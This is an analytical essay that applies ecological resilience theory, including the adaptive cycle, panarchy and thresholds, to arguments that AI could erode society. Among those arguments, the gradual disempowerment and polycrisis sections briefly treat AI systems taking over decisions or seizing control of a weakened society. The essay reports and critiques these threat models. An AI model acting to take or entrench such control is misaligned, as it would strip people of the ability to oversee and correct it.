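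Holling calls growth and conservation the *forward loop*, which is slow and fairly predictable. Release and reorganisation form the *back loop*, which is unpredictable and, in ecosystems, faster. He thinks individuals have their greatest chance to influence events during a back loop, for good or ill, and gives Gandhi and Hitler as examples.

### Two cycles in Western Australia

Allison and Hobbs use the model to describe the farming region of Western Australia, where they find two cycles between 1889 and 2003.

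The first forward loop lasted from 1889 to 1929. The government built railways and offered land on easy terms, wheat and wool sold well, and settlers had cleared half the region by the late 1920s. The release phase came with the Great Depression and the Second World War, when prices hit record lows, drought set in and farmers abandoned their land. Between 1945 and 1949, the remaining farmers merged farms and adopted new technology.

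Growth then resumed on a larger scale. Between 1949 and 1969, farmers cleared 364,000 hectares a year, ten times the rate of the previous two decades, until only about a tenth of the region remained uncleared. Overproduction, falling prices, wheat quotas and dry weather brought another release in the 1970s. Farmers' groups and conservation groups formed an alliance in the 1980s, and governments have been reorganising land management ever since.

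The clearing is an example of success creating fragility. Each cleared hectare added to the harvest almost at once. But clearing also slowly made the soil salty, as in the Goulburn-Broken catchment, and by 2000 salt affected 16% of the region.

The case is weaker evidence that rigidity causes release. Allison and Hobbs attribute the changes in land use mainly to the world economy, with national and state institutions passing on its effects. The Great Depression would have hurt wheat farmers in any phase of the cycle.

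It is also unclear which phase the region had reached by 2003. Allison and Hobbs place it in reorganisation, with high potential and low connectedness. But they add that if the model includes pollution, falling population and resource depletion, the region may be in a "lock-in trap", with low potential and high connectedness. The choice of variables can therefore reverse the region's scores on two of the three properties.

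### Poverty traps and rigidity traps

If potential, connectedness and resilience can each be high or low, they form eight combinations, and the cycle uses only four. Two of the others are the *poverty trap*, in which all three properties are low, and the *rigidity trap*, in which all three are high. A system in either trap may stay there for a long time instead of moving on to the next phase.

*Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems* (Abel, Cumming and Anderies, 2006) describes a poverty trap in the communal farming areas of southeastern Zimbabwe. The population grew twentyfold in a century, and families came to rely on food aid and on money from relatives working elsewhere. They had too little left over to invest in anything different.

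A rigidity trap is harder to identify, because it differs from late conservation only in its level of resilience. Both are wealthy and tightly connected, but a system in late conservation is about to break down, while one in a rigidity trap may last for decades. To tell them apart, an observer would have to measure how large a shock the system could survive, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

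The timber industry in Alaska's Tongass National Forest illustrates the problem. *Growth and collapse of a resource system* (Beier, Lovecraft and Chapin, 2009) reports that subsidised long-term leases helped the industry withstand market swings. The leases also made it increasingly rigid, and it collapsed in the early 1990s. Someone who had studied only how well it coped with market swings might have called it a rigidity trap and expected it to last. Renewal didn't follow quickly either. *Factors Influencing Adaptive Capacity in the Reorganization of Forest Management in Alaska* reports that 15 years later, the reorganisation of the forest's governance had not progressed.

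### Panarchy: revolt and remember

*Panarchy* is a set of adaptive cycles at different scales, each able to influence the others. Holling and his colleagues combined the name of the Greek god Pan with "hierarchy" to make the word. Smaller cycles usually run faster. For example, a leaf lasts a season, a tree a century and a forest much longer.

*Revolt* is a change that starts in a small, fast cycle and spreads to a larger, slower one. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006) suggest in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* that this can happen in two ways. Many small cycles may reach release at the same time, or they may be so tightly linked that one release triggers the rest. If all the patches in a forest are the same age, a fire or pest can cross the whole landscape, whereas a mixture of ages tends to stop it.

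Suppose a country has 20 district courts, each with a 5% chance of breaking down in any given year. On average, one breaks down each year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least half the courts fail in the same year is about one in 90 million, so working courts can almost always take over the cases. If all 20 depend on one filing system and fail together, the average is still one breakdown a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that the country has no working district court.

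*Remember* is the influence of a larger, slower system on the renewal of a smaller one. A burnt patch regrows from seeds stored in the surrounding forest, and an organisation or institution can preserve knowledge that a damaged community has lost. Walker and colleagues think this influence is strongest when the larger system is in its conservation phase. If the larger system is also in a back loop, it contributes less to the renewal, and the smaller one is more likely to become something new.

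Abel and colleagues give an example from western New South Wales, Australia, where European diseases and British settlers broke up Aboriginal society in the nineteenth century. Colonisation was slower and less complete in other parts of the country, so more Aboriginal culture survived there. Communities in those areas later produced leaders who won legal rights to land, and their traditions helped people in New South Wales rebuild their own. The researchers think this cultural memory was the main reason renewal was possible.

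A larger system can also cause a collapse and then fail to help. In Zimbabwe after 2001, the government's land reform settled 300 families on two wildlife ranches. Each family received 157 hectares, but Abel and colleagues estimated that a household needed about 500 to live without outside support. The government didn't deliver the fencing, water and cattle dips it had planned. Drought and disease killed the settlers' livestock, and the settlers said they were worse off than before.

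Abel and colleagues warn that heavy subsidies can reduce people's ability to organise themselves, and recommend ending outside support once local people have clearly begun organising themselves.

### What follows for a claim of erosion

If the model is right, anyone who claims that a breakdown would be permanent has to explain why renewal would fail, for instance because the breakdown would destroy too much money, skill or trust. Holling writes that back loops in natural systems lead to renewal "or, rarely, to collapse", but he doesn't count either outcome. Renewal can also come too late to help the people who live through the breakdown. In 2006, Abel and colleagues still placed Aboriginal society in New South Wales in reorganisation, more than 150 years after its first collapse.

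The model also gives a reason to look for fragility in successful systems, such as Holling's cattle ranches, as well as in institutions that are visibly getting worse. The warning signs would be the loss of spare staff, alternative suppliers and other ways of doing the work. An institution worn down by repeated harm might lose these too, but its results would probably also get worse.

A local collapse is survivable if the larger system is intact and the people in it are willing to help. Anyone who argues that a whole society could fail therefore also has to show that many local failures would happen together, or that the national or international institutions that normally help would be failing too.

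### How well the cycle has held up

In 2006, Walker and colleagues drew up 14 propositions about resilience after comparing 15 regions around the world. They described the propositions as "not sufficiently well defined to be considered formal hypotheses" and said they would be disappointed if their paper did not seem obsolete within a few years.

MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022), in *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, traced how later research had treated the 2006 paper's propositions. Of the 627 publications they found citing it, 302 referred to no specific proposition. They could not use another 72, mostly because they couldn't get the full text or tell which proposition the publication meant. That left 253 publications. They also searched more widely for work that used the same ideas without citing the paper.

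According to their summary, researchers had tested 11 of the 14 propositions, substantially advanced seven and heavily criticised three. Their detailed table, however, marks only ten as tested. These categories record what researchers did with a proposition, so one could count as tested even if the results went against it.

The propositions that matter most for the adaptive cycle received little scrutiny. Researchers tested the proposition on variations in the cycle but did not advance it, and most of the 21 publications that referred to it only used the four phases as a framework. Researchers used the proposition on links between scales, which covers revolt and remember, but did not test it. Only six articles focused directly on how such links affect an adaptive cycle.

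The three heavily criticised propositions are that three to five variables are enough to explain the important changes in a system, one about the definition of transformation, and that a single framework can cover both ecosystems and societies. None of them is about the cycle itself. The erosion argument can borrow from ecology only if the third is true, and Walker and colleagues had doubts about it in 2006. They knew of few clear examples of thresholds in societies, and asked whether social systems have stable states like those of ecosystems.

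Abel and colleagues tested the cycle more directly, using five releases from Zimbabwe and New South Wales. They counted a loss of capital as a release if it was large enough that people had to rebuild the capital or bring it in from outside. According to the model, a release should usually come late in the conservation phase, after a decline in resilience.

| Release | Condition beforehand |
|---|---|
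| Ranchers in Zimbabwe give up cattle for wildlife | Apparently late conservation |
| Zimbabwe's government settles farmers on wildlife ranches | Not late conservation; no sign of declining resilience |
| Colonisation breaks up Aboriginal society | Probably never in late conservation; no sign of declining resilience |
| Aboriginal people lose their place on sheep stations | No sign of late conservation, but resilience already declining |
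| Drought and recession ruin sheep farmers, 1895–1902 | Growth |

Only the cattle ranches fit the expected phase. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the histories partly because they knew them well. They estimated capital using their own judgement. They also classified sheep farming as having been in its growth phase based on how it developed afterwards, which nobody could have known at the time.

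A more basic problem is that researchers disagree about what the theory predicts, and they can't test the cycle properly until they agree. According to Abel and colleagues, the theory predicts that resilience grows during conservation and collapses at release, whereas Allison and Hobbs list it as already low during conservation. If resilience grows until release, the lack of an earlier decline is no evidence against the theory.

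The model also allows many exceptions to the cycle. Walker and colleagues note that a bog can turn into a forest without a release phase, as soil builds up and the water level falls. An election can reorganise political power without destroying resources. A currency crisis can destroy a new market before it reaches the conservation phase, and some systems stay between growth and conservation for a long time. These observations are sensible, but a model is hard to refute if its phases can be missing, repeated or indefinitely long.

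### Measuring the cycle

zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, tried to replace such judgements with calculations. Their method starts with a record of each part of a system over time, such as the abundance of each plant species in a field. For every pair of parts, it estimates how much the past of one improves a prediction of the other's next value, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. This quantity, called transfer entropy, gives the strength of a link in a network.

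Let Tᵢⱼ be the strength of the link from part i to part j, T the sum of all the links, Oᵢ the total leaving part i, and Iⱼ the total arriving at part j. Then

potential = −Σ Tᵢⱼ log(Tᵢⱼ/T)

connectedness = Σ Tᵢⱼ log(Tᵢⱼ T / (Oᵢ Iⱼ))

Potential is high when information flows along many different links. Connectedness is high when a large amount flows along specialised routes, so that you can tell where information is going from where it came from. Resilience is calculated from the eigenvalues of matrices that describe the network, and is low when a small change could easily cut off part of the network.

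Three invented networks, each with three parts, show how the measures behave:

| Network | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part linked to both others (six links of 0.5) | 5.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| A one-way loop (three links of 1) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| The same loop with links of 2 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.75 |

The first two networks carry the same total, but the loop has only one route from each part to the next, so it is more specialised and less resilient. This matches the idea of a system that is efficient but fragile.

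The third network shows a weakness in the method. It has the same pattern as the second, but potential and connectedness have doubled and resilience has halved. Resilience halves because zu Castell and Schrenk scale it by dividing by the strongest link. When all the links strengthen together, the three measures therefore change as expected in a shift from growth to conservation, whether or not the system is making that shift.

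In a computer simulation of 24 interacting genotypes, connectedness peaked when resilience was low and fell when resilience was high. The researchers say this matches the adaptive cycle perfectly, but some of the match could come from the scaling.

They also analysed 19 economic and social indicators for Germany, Greece and Italy from 2004 to 2015. Germany completed a full cycle, with a breakdown in 2010–11, a recovery and another breakdown in 2013. For Greece, the method indicated growth and conservation between 2011 and 2013, even though the interest rate on government bonds rose steeply at the start of that period as lenders lost trust. The researchers suggest that foreign assistance was supporting the economy while the markets still doubted the government. This may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

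In a Kansas field with 39 plant species, a breakdown began in 2013, a year before one of the planned burns, and resilience didn't recover as the model predicts. The researchers blame drought and conclude that their results support the cycle overall, though they could not confirm that release and reorganisation (the back loop) are usually shorter than growth and conservation (the forward loop). In Western Australia, too, the second back loop had lasted 34 years by 2003, longer than the 20-year forward loop before it.

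For the countries and the field, the researchers estimated some networks from only six or seven yearly values and filled in points between them by interpolation. They tested whether individual links could be due to chance, but those tests don't show that the phases follow one another in the order the model requires.

### Prediction or description?

Holling saw adaptive cycles in forests, wetlands, research institutes and his own intellectual life, which he divided into periods of seven to ten years. In 2004 he suggested that the world was entering a back loop, which had begun with the fall of the Berlin Wall. He didn't say when it would end or what would replace the old order. Almost any period of history includes enough breakdown and rebuilding to fit such a forecast.

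Abel and colleagues came closer to a useful prediction when they said they thought sheep farming in New South Wales was late in the conservation phase and might soon collapse. They cited rising costs, competition from artificial fibres and a lack of new grazing land, which an economist could have identified without the cycle. They found the model useful for recognising changes in a system's behaviour but concluded that explaining a particular case requires theories from other disciplines.

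Sundstrom and Allen (2019), in *The adaptive cycle*, argue that the cycle reflects internal dynamics fundamental to complex adaptive systems, and that researchers can measure it with indicators from thermodynamics. They want measurements at every scale of a panarchy. *Quantifying the adaptive cycle* (2015) accepts that researchers have used the model mainly as a metaphor, and tests some of its premises on plankton in the Baltic Sea. Plankton are a good choice because they bloom every spring and summer, so researchers can watch the process repeat each year, which they can't do with the collapse and recovery of a country's institutions.

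Measuring the phases would not show that they predict anything. A fair test would be to classify many similar organisations by phase in advance, then check whether those in late conservation broke down more often than the others after shocks of the same size. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, researchers can use the adaptive cycle to decide where to look for fragility, but not to estimate how likely a collapse is.

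Revolt and remember may be easier to test, because testing them doesn't require identifying the four phases. Researchers could check whether failures spread further among courts that share software, and whether courts recover sooner when a working court nearby can lend them staff.

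## Which conception the AI erosion arguments use

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk" but never defines "resilience", even though the accumulative hypothesis depends on it. We therefore can't compare definitions, as ecologists who disagree about the adaptive cycle can. To find out which meaning she or any other writer is using, we have to look at the wording and at what must be true for the conclusion to follow. The wording may suggest one meaning while the conclusion requires another. For example, a writer may describe slow recovery and then predict a permanent collapse, which slow recovery alone can't cause.

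### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh proposed the hypothesis as an alternative to what she calls the decisive view. In that view, one extremely capable AI system abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world's resources to do so. Kasirzadeh doesn't reject this possibility, but she argues that a catastrophe could also grow out of harms that researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses. Many ordinary AI systems, each in its own part of society, would cause these harms, and the harms would make one another worse.

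She takes the stages of the process from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system interact. The process starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effects spread to whatever depends on that model, much as one mistaken trade can set off a chain of automated trades. They then compound, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the error returns to where it started and grows with each round. Finally, at a critical threshold, one more small push abruptly changes the whole system, which she compares to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

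Kasirzadeh applies the scheme to economic, political and military systems. In politics, for example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Each round would weaken democratic institutions further.

Her analogies mix two ways of getting closer to collapse, rising pressure and growing weakness. The glass breaks because the pressure rises, not because the glass gets weaker. Similarly, the build-up of nuclear weapons makes a catastrophic war more likely but doesn't make a country less able to survive a given attack. The accumulative hypothesis depends on society itself weakening. Her comparison with greenhouse gases fits it better, because each emission is minor but together they change the conditions everyone lives in.

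### The perfect storm of 2040

To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack infrastructure. Surveillance is so common that people censor themselves. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

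Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

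The scenario poorly illustrates one part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society once it is fragile enough, because the attack leaves billions of people without electricity. A shock that large might also wreck a society with healthy institutions, in which case the years of erosion made no difference. Two variations would be more informative. In one, the same weakened world suffers a two-day blackout in a single country. In the other, the full attack hits a world with trusted governments and stable markets. If the first ended in collapse and the second in recovery, the erosion would explain the collapse.

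She also calls the cyberattack "the tipping point", though in the institution model it would be a shock. The difference matters for policy, because a government can guard against a particular attack without making society any less fragile.

### A smaller basin or a slower recovery?

Most of Kasirzadeh's wording points to ecological resilience. She writes of critical thresholds, shrinking safety margins, a triggering event and a collapse from which society can't recover.

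Two details point to speed of return instead. In a graph comparing the two hypotheses, the line for the accumulative one has zigzags, which, according to a note, represent local recoveries within a trend towards greater fragility. This looks like the court that suffers a new software fault before clearing the backlog from the last one. Kasirzadeh also writes that as harms build up, "the system's capacity for self-correction diminishes", so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce existing problems than to resolve them.

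A small model shows how far the idea of self-correction can take the argument. Let u be the amount of damage, c the rate at which people repair it, and g the rate at which damage causes more damage. Then

du/dt = (g − c)u

Suppose g is 0.2 per year and c is 0.8. Damage then shrinks at 0.6 per year, which gives a return time of 20 months. If c falls to 0.3, the return time grows to ten years. If c falls to 0.1, damage doubles about every seven years. Weakening self-correction therefore slows recovery at first and later leads to the loss of the equilibrium.

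But in this model, the size of a shock doesn't determine whether society recovers. Society recovers from any shock as long as c is larger than g, and even a trivial shock grows once c is smaller. Kasirzadeh's society instead survives many small disruptions before one event triggers its collapse. That requires a threshold some distance from the equilibrium, so her conclusion depends on ecological resilience. Slower self-correction may be one reason the basin shrinks.

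Kasirzadeh says little about where the threshold is. In a note, she suggests that setting one would involve risk assessment, historical trends, expert consensus and regular monitoring, and she leaves its value for other work. Experts can set a threshold for action, but the edge of a basin exists or doesn't regardless of what they agree on. In another note, she mentions catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that explains how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps. She thinks it fits her subject well but is too technical to apply in the paper. So she describes a threshold without a model that contains one, and supports the idea by analogy with power grids, financial markets and the climate.

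Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also reads the hypothesis in terms of thresholds. Her example is the banking system, where decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. Until reserves fell to a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules.

A made-up example shows why nobody would notice. Suppose there are ten banks, and in a bad year the customers of one of them withdraw £10 million. If each bank holds £5 million in reserve, the troubled bank pays out its own £5 million and borrows the rest from the others. If each holds only £1.1 million, the ten banks together have £11 million, which is still enough. Reserves could therefore fall by 78%, from £5 million to £1.1 million per bank, while every customer still got paid on time. If each bank held £0.9 million, they would have £9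 million in total and couldn't cover the withdrawals.

This is the clearest case for reading the hypothesis as a claim about ecological resilience. It also suggests a remedy. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a large shock that hasn't happened, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Banks are unusually easy to test, though, because a regulator can count their reserves in pounds.

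### Two objections to the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a collapse to stay local, but it is less helpful on whether the collapse would be permanent. The pandemic did enormous damage without causing an unrecoverable collapse, and international connections also helped countries get vaccines. In the 2040 scenario, nobody can send help because every government is in crisis at once. That would explain why recovery fails, but Kasirzadeh assumes these simultaneous crises without giving evidence that they are likely.

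Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless in practice. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage. The paperclip story is simple but leaves out how AI interacts with society, whereas regulators can use a more realistic account to decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system.

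The reply shows that the hypothesis could guide research, but not that anyone can use it yet to assess a risk. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the monitoring would need significant development and that nobody has settled which early-warning signals to look for. She recommends computer simulations as the next step. She also writes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but even if she is right, this only compares two untested possibilities.

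### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe might not need a trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which economies keep growing and governments keep working, but people slowly lose their influence over both.

The AI erosion arguments start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without people. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers can't mistreat the population too badly, because the soldiers might refuse orders. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want, even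 if everyone keeps the right to vote.

Their best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, so they can listen to them less and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army instead. The comparison is useful but limited, because a rentier state still needs human soldiers and officials. It shows what happens when a government loses only one of its reasons to listen to its people.

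Labour's share of income stayed stable through a century of automation, which seems to count against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex work, while AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who tracked only wages would conclude that AI was increasing workers' economic power until shortly before they lost it.

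Competition would drive the process. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against limits on AI. Attempts to help may backfire. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, it solves the immediate problem but leaves those people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

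Kulveit and colleagues use the word "resilience" only when quoting Kasirzadeh. They mention "adaptive capacity" once, in a warning that AI may develop faster than regulators can adjust. Their central term is "alignment", the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want.

Their argument can nonetheless be described in the ecologists' terms. In the milder version of their scenario, crime falls, public services become more efficient and the economy booms. A state like this might recover from shocks faster than today's states and survive larger shocks, so neither engineering nor ecological resilience has to fall. But people become less able to correct the system's course or replace the system. This is closest to a loss of adaptive and transformative capacity, though the fit isn't exact, because people might know how to change a bad law but have no leverage over those who could change it.

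### Would disempowerment be a stable state?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be "effectively irreversible". They point out that even history's worst regimes relied on people, so a regime that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. AI could remove that limit, since a government with automated police and soldiers could stop a protest before it began. In the most extreme version of their scenario, states put their own survival above any human goal.

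In terms of basins, this means that AI could stabilize a bad state of affairs that used to be unstable. The danger is then too much resilience, as with the dictatorships that Carpenter's group mentioned. Responding to this argument by making every institution more resilient could make the problem worse.

It is less clear that there are two basins. Suppose taxes on work fall from 80% of a government's revenue to 20% over twenty years, and people's influence falls with them. If influence depends only on that share, there is one equilibrium at any time, and it moves down as the share falls. Raising the share back to 80% would restore people's influence. The loss is permanent, and the system shows hysteresis, only if people with little influence can't get the share raised, perhaps because the companies that pay the rest of the revenue block any attempt.

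The loop between economic and political power makes this plausible. But a loop produces a second stable state only if it is strong enough, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong this one is. It leaves the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised to future research. Competition between countries could also make the loss hard to reverse, even without a second stable state inside any country. A country that went back to human labour might fall behind the others and have to give up the attempt.

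### Several harms at once

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) combines elements of both arguments. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI could cause many kinds of harm, which could make one another much worse and lead to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that for the next few decades no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI like the paperclip maker.

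The interaction between harms doesn't require a threshold. In one of his examples, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more likely to believe disinformation. Let H be the initial harm, and suppose each trip round this loop adds a fraction q of the harm from the previous trip. The total is then

H + qH + q²H + … = H/(1 − q)

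The loop doubles the harm if q is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if q is 0.9, but in both cases the total levels off. The harm grows without limit only if q reaches 1. Bales is most concerned about loops in which the extra harm fades slowly or not at all, which correspond to values of q close to 1 or above it. Whether any real loop is that strong is an empirical question that he doesn't try to answer.

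He argues that harms would interact mainly because some of them reduce society's "capacity to respond to challenges". Inequality can shut ambitious people out of the elite and make them willing to overthrow it, and the resulting conflict weakens the state. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may not notice the damage, or may see little reason to repair it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. These are losses of adaptive capacity because they make people worse at noticing problems and acting on them.

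Bales also describes exhaustion, which is slightly different. During the worst months of Covid-19, British hospitals had little room for anything else. A full hospital can't absorb another emergency, even if its managers still learn as well as ever. This loss of ecological resilience lasts only until the beds empty. Repeated disasters can also cause what researchers call disaster fatigue, which could last longer. People become defeatist and institutions stop working properly.

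The catastrophe could take three forms. A few people or countries could gain extreme power, AI systems could end up making most of the important decisions, or an AI could seize control of a society too weak to stop it. The first fits badly with a general loss of capacity, because a dictatorship with AI surveillance is a very capable state. Bales recognises this and suggests that capacity might fall in some countries and rise in others. Capacity might also fall, let someone stage a coup, and then rise under the new regime. "Society's capacity" therefore has the same defect as "societal resilience", because it can rise for the rulers while falling for everyone else.

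The historical research on inequality gives some support to the middle of this argument, but Bales calls the final step to catastrophe speculative. He also leaves out most ways AI could help, such as better defences against cyberattacks, because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to find risks, but it means readers can't use the argument to judge how likely a polycrisis is, and Bales claims only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

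### Efficiency and the loss of variety

The argument closest to Holling's own concerns is in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment that the German Informatics Society published in December 2025. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that the resilience of farms, ecosystems and infrastructure often depends on diversity and redundancy, and that using AI to increase short-term efficiency tends to remove both. Holling's cattle ranchers did the same to the African grasslands, and an AI system that recommends the same few profitable crops to every farmer could do it faster and over a larger area.

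The assessment describes several losses in quick succession as losses of "resilience". Data centres and mines that use up water or break up habitats make nature less able to absorb shocks, which is a loss of ecological resilience. A country that invests heavily in one kind of infrastructure loses adaptive capacity, because changing course becomes expensive. Farmers who rely on software and forget traditional techniques may have nothing to fall back on if the software fails. Forgetting these techniques could reduce both ecological resilience and adaptive capacity, because they help farmers survive a bad year and try something new.

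Schön and colleagues base these claims on six interviews, two for each of three industries, and on a review of other research, done without a systematic protocol. They present the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problems are. They worry that whole industries will come to depend on the same few AI models, so that one fault could affect everyone, but one of their interviews counts partly against this. An expert in waste-sorting robots said their company had tried to build a single model for all kinds of waste and found that it took too much effort. Another team found that a model trained at one recycling plant failed at a second plant nearby. At least in that industry, local differences have limited how uniform the technology can become.

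Their conclusion is also more modest than Kasirzadeh's. They warn of fragile systems and spreading failures, and describe the effects as potentially irreversible. One can show that a farm with one crop is more vulnerable to disease than a farm with five without showing that society has a second stable state.

### Institutions that can no longer adapt

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make the most direct argument about adaptation in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They write that the real power of institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press is their "ability to evolve and adapt" while people continue to accept them as legitimate. They argue that this ability comes from everyday contact between the people who work in these institutions, who learn from one another, take intellectual risks and challenge how things are done.

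They argue that AI's *affordances*, the uses that its design makes easy, undermine all this by eroding expertise, cutting decisions short and isolating people from one another. A young lawyer who asks a chatbot instead of a senior colleague gets an answer sooner, but the colleague never hears the question and so never has to reconsider the usual answer. Introducing an interview with the two professors in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) explains that the harm doesn't necessarily come from misuse. If so, rules against misuse won't prevent it.

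This argument is about adaptive capacity and involves no shock. But Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI is likely to destroy institutions, and a loss of adaptive capacity isn't enough to show that. An institution that can't adapt may last for decades if its circumstances don't change. It fails when they change and it can't respond. AI could plausibly make a court worse at learning and also flood it with new kinds of cases, but each effect needs its own evidence.

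Losing expertise could also reduce ecological resilience, as losing experienced judges did in the invented court. Such a court might collapse in the next flood even if it never needed to learn anything new.

The strength of the claim varies. The title and the phrase "death sentence" suggest that destruction is certain. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's short notice about the article, quotes a closing warning that institutions will dissolve "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread", which implies that rules might save them. In a favourable review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, the reviewer concedes that even someone unenthusiastic about AI may find a lot to disagree with.

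### The arguments side by side

None of the five arguments rests mainly on engineering resilience, the kind that is easiest to measure. Only Kasirzadeh's argument requires a shock that pushes society over a threshold, so it most needs evidence of a second stable state.

| Argument | System | Disturbance | Conception implied | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis (Kasirzadeh) | Global society, especially its economic, political and military systems | Many small AI harms, then a trigger | Ecological resilience, with some wording about speed of return | An invented scenario; analogies with finance, power grids and climate |
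| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Economies, cultures and states | No shock; AI steadily replaces people | Adaptive and transformative capacity; the bad end state may be very resilient | Economic reasoning; the history of rentier states |
| Polycrisis (Bales) | Society's capacity to deal with problems | Several AI harms at the same time | Mainly adaptive capacity | Research on inequality and unrest; Covid-19; speculation about the final step |
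| Loss of diversity and redundancy (Schön and colleagues) | Farms, ecosystems and infrastructure | Technical faults, cyberattacks and environmental damage | Ecological resilience and adaptive capacity | A literature review; six interviews as illustrations |
| Destruction of institutions (Hartzog and Silbey) | The rule of law, universities and the press | Ordinary use of AI | Adaptive capacity | Reasoning from what AI's design makes easy |

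## Models in which AI use wears down human capability

Two models published in 2026 include a calculation of where a threshold would lie, which all five arguments lack. In both models, people lose an ability because AI does the work that used to maintain it, and the equations show which assumptions produce a collapse.

### Adaptive capacity as a stock

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats adaptive capacity as a stock that grows or shrinks over time, like savings. The stock, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the ability of a worker, firm or research team to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. AI use, a, also runs from 0 to 1, and it changes the amount of exploration, s:

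s = s₀ − αa

Here s₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and α is how much of it each unit of AI use replaces. A program that supplies finished answers has a positive α. The stock then changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity people build through exploration, and the second is the capacity they lose through routine work. The parameters η and ρ set the speeds of the two processes.

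Battu illustrates the model with η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. Gains and losses then balance when z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s). When s is above 0.5, this equation has two solutions. The higher is a stable state, and the lower is the threshold.

| AI use, a | Exploration, s | High state | Threshold | Distance between them | Return rate near the high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 2.94 |
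| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When AI use (a) rises from 0 to 0.5, capacity falls by only a quarter, but the distance to the threshold falls by more than half, and recovery from a small loss takes over four times as long. At a = 0.583, the two solutions meet and the high state disappears. Above that level of AI use, capacity falls towards zero.

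This is an ordinary case of critical slowing down, so in principle there would be a warning. But someone would have to measure z to see it, and Battu points out that people can complete familiar tasks efficiently while their capacity falls. Output could even rise. The collapse can also be slow. At a = 0.6, just past the critical level, capacity takes about 30 units of time to fall from 0.95 to 0.1, compared with about four at full AI use.

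### Why the exponent matters

The threshold exists because γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2 and a small stock, halving z cuts the gains to about a quarter but the losses only to a half, so below some level the losses exceed the gains. Battu justifies γ > 1 on the grounds that an hour of exploration builds more capacity where there are already mentors, good routines and people who remember what was tried before.

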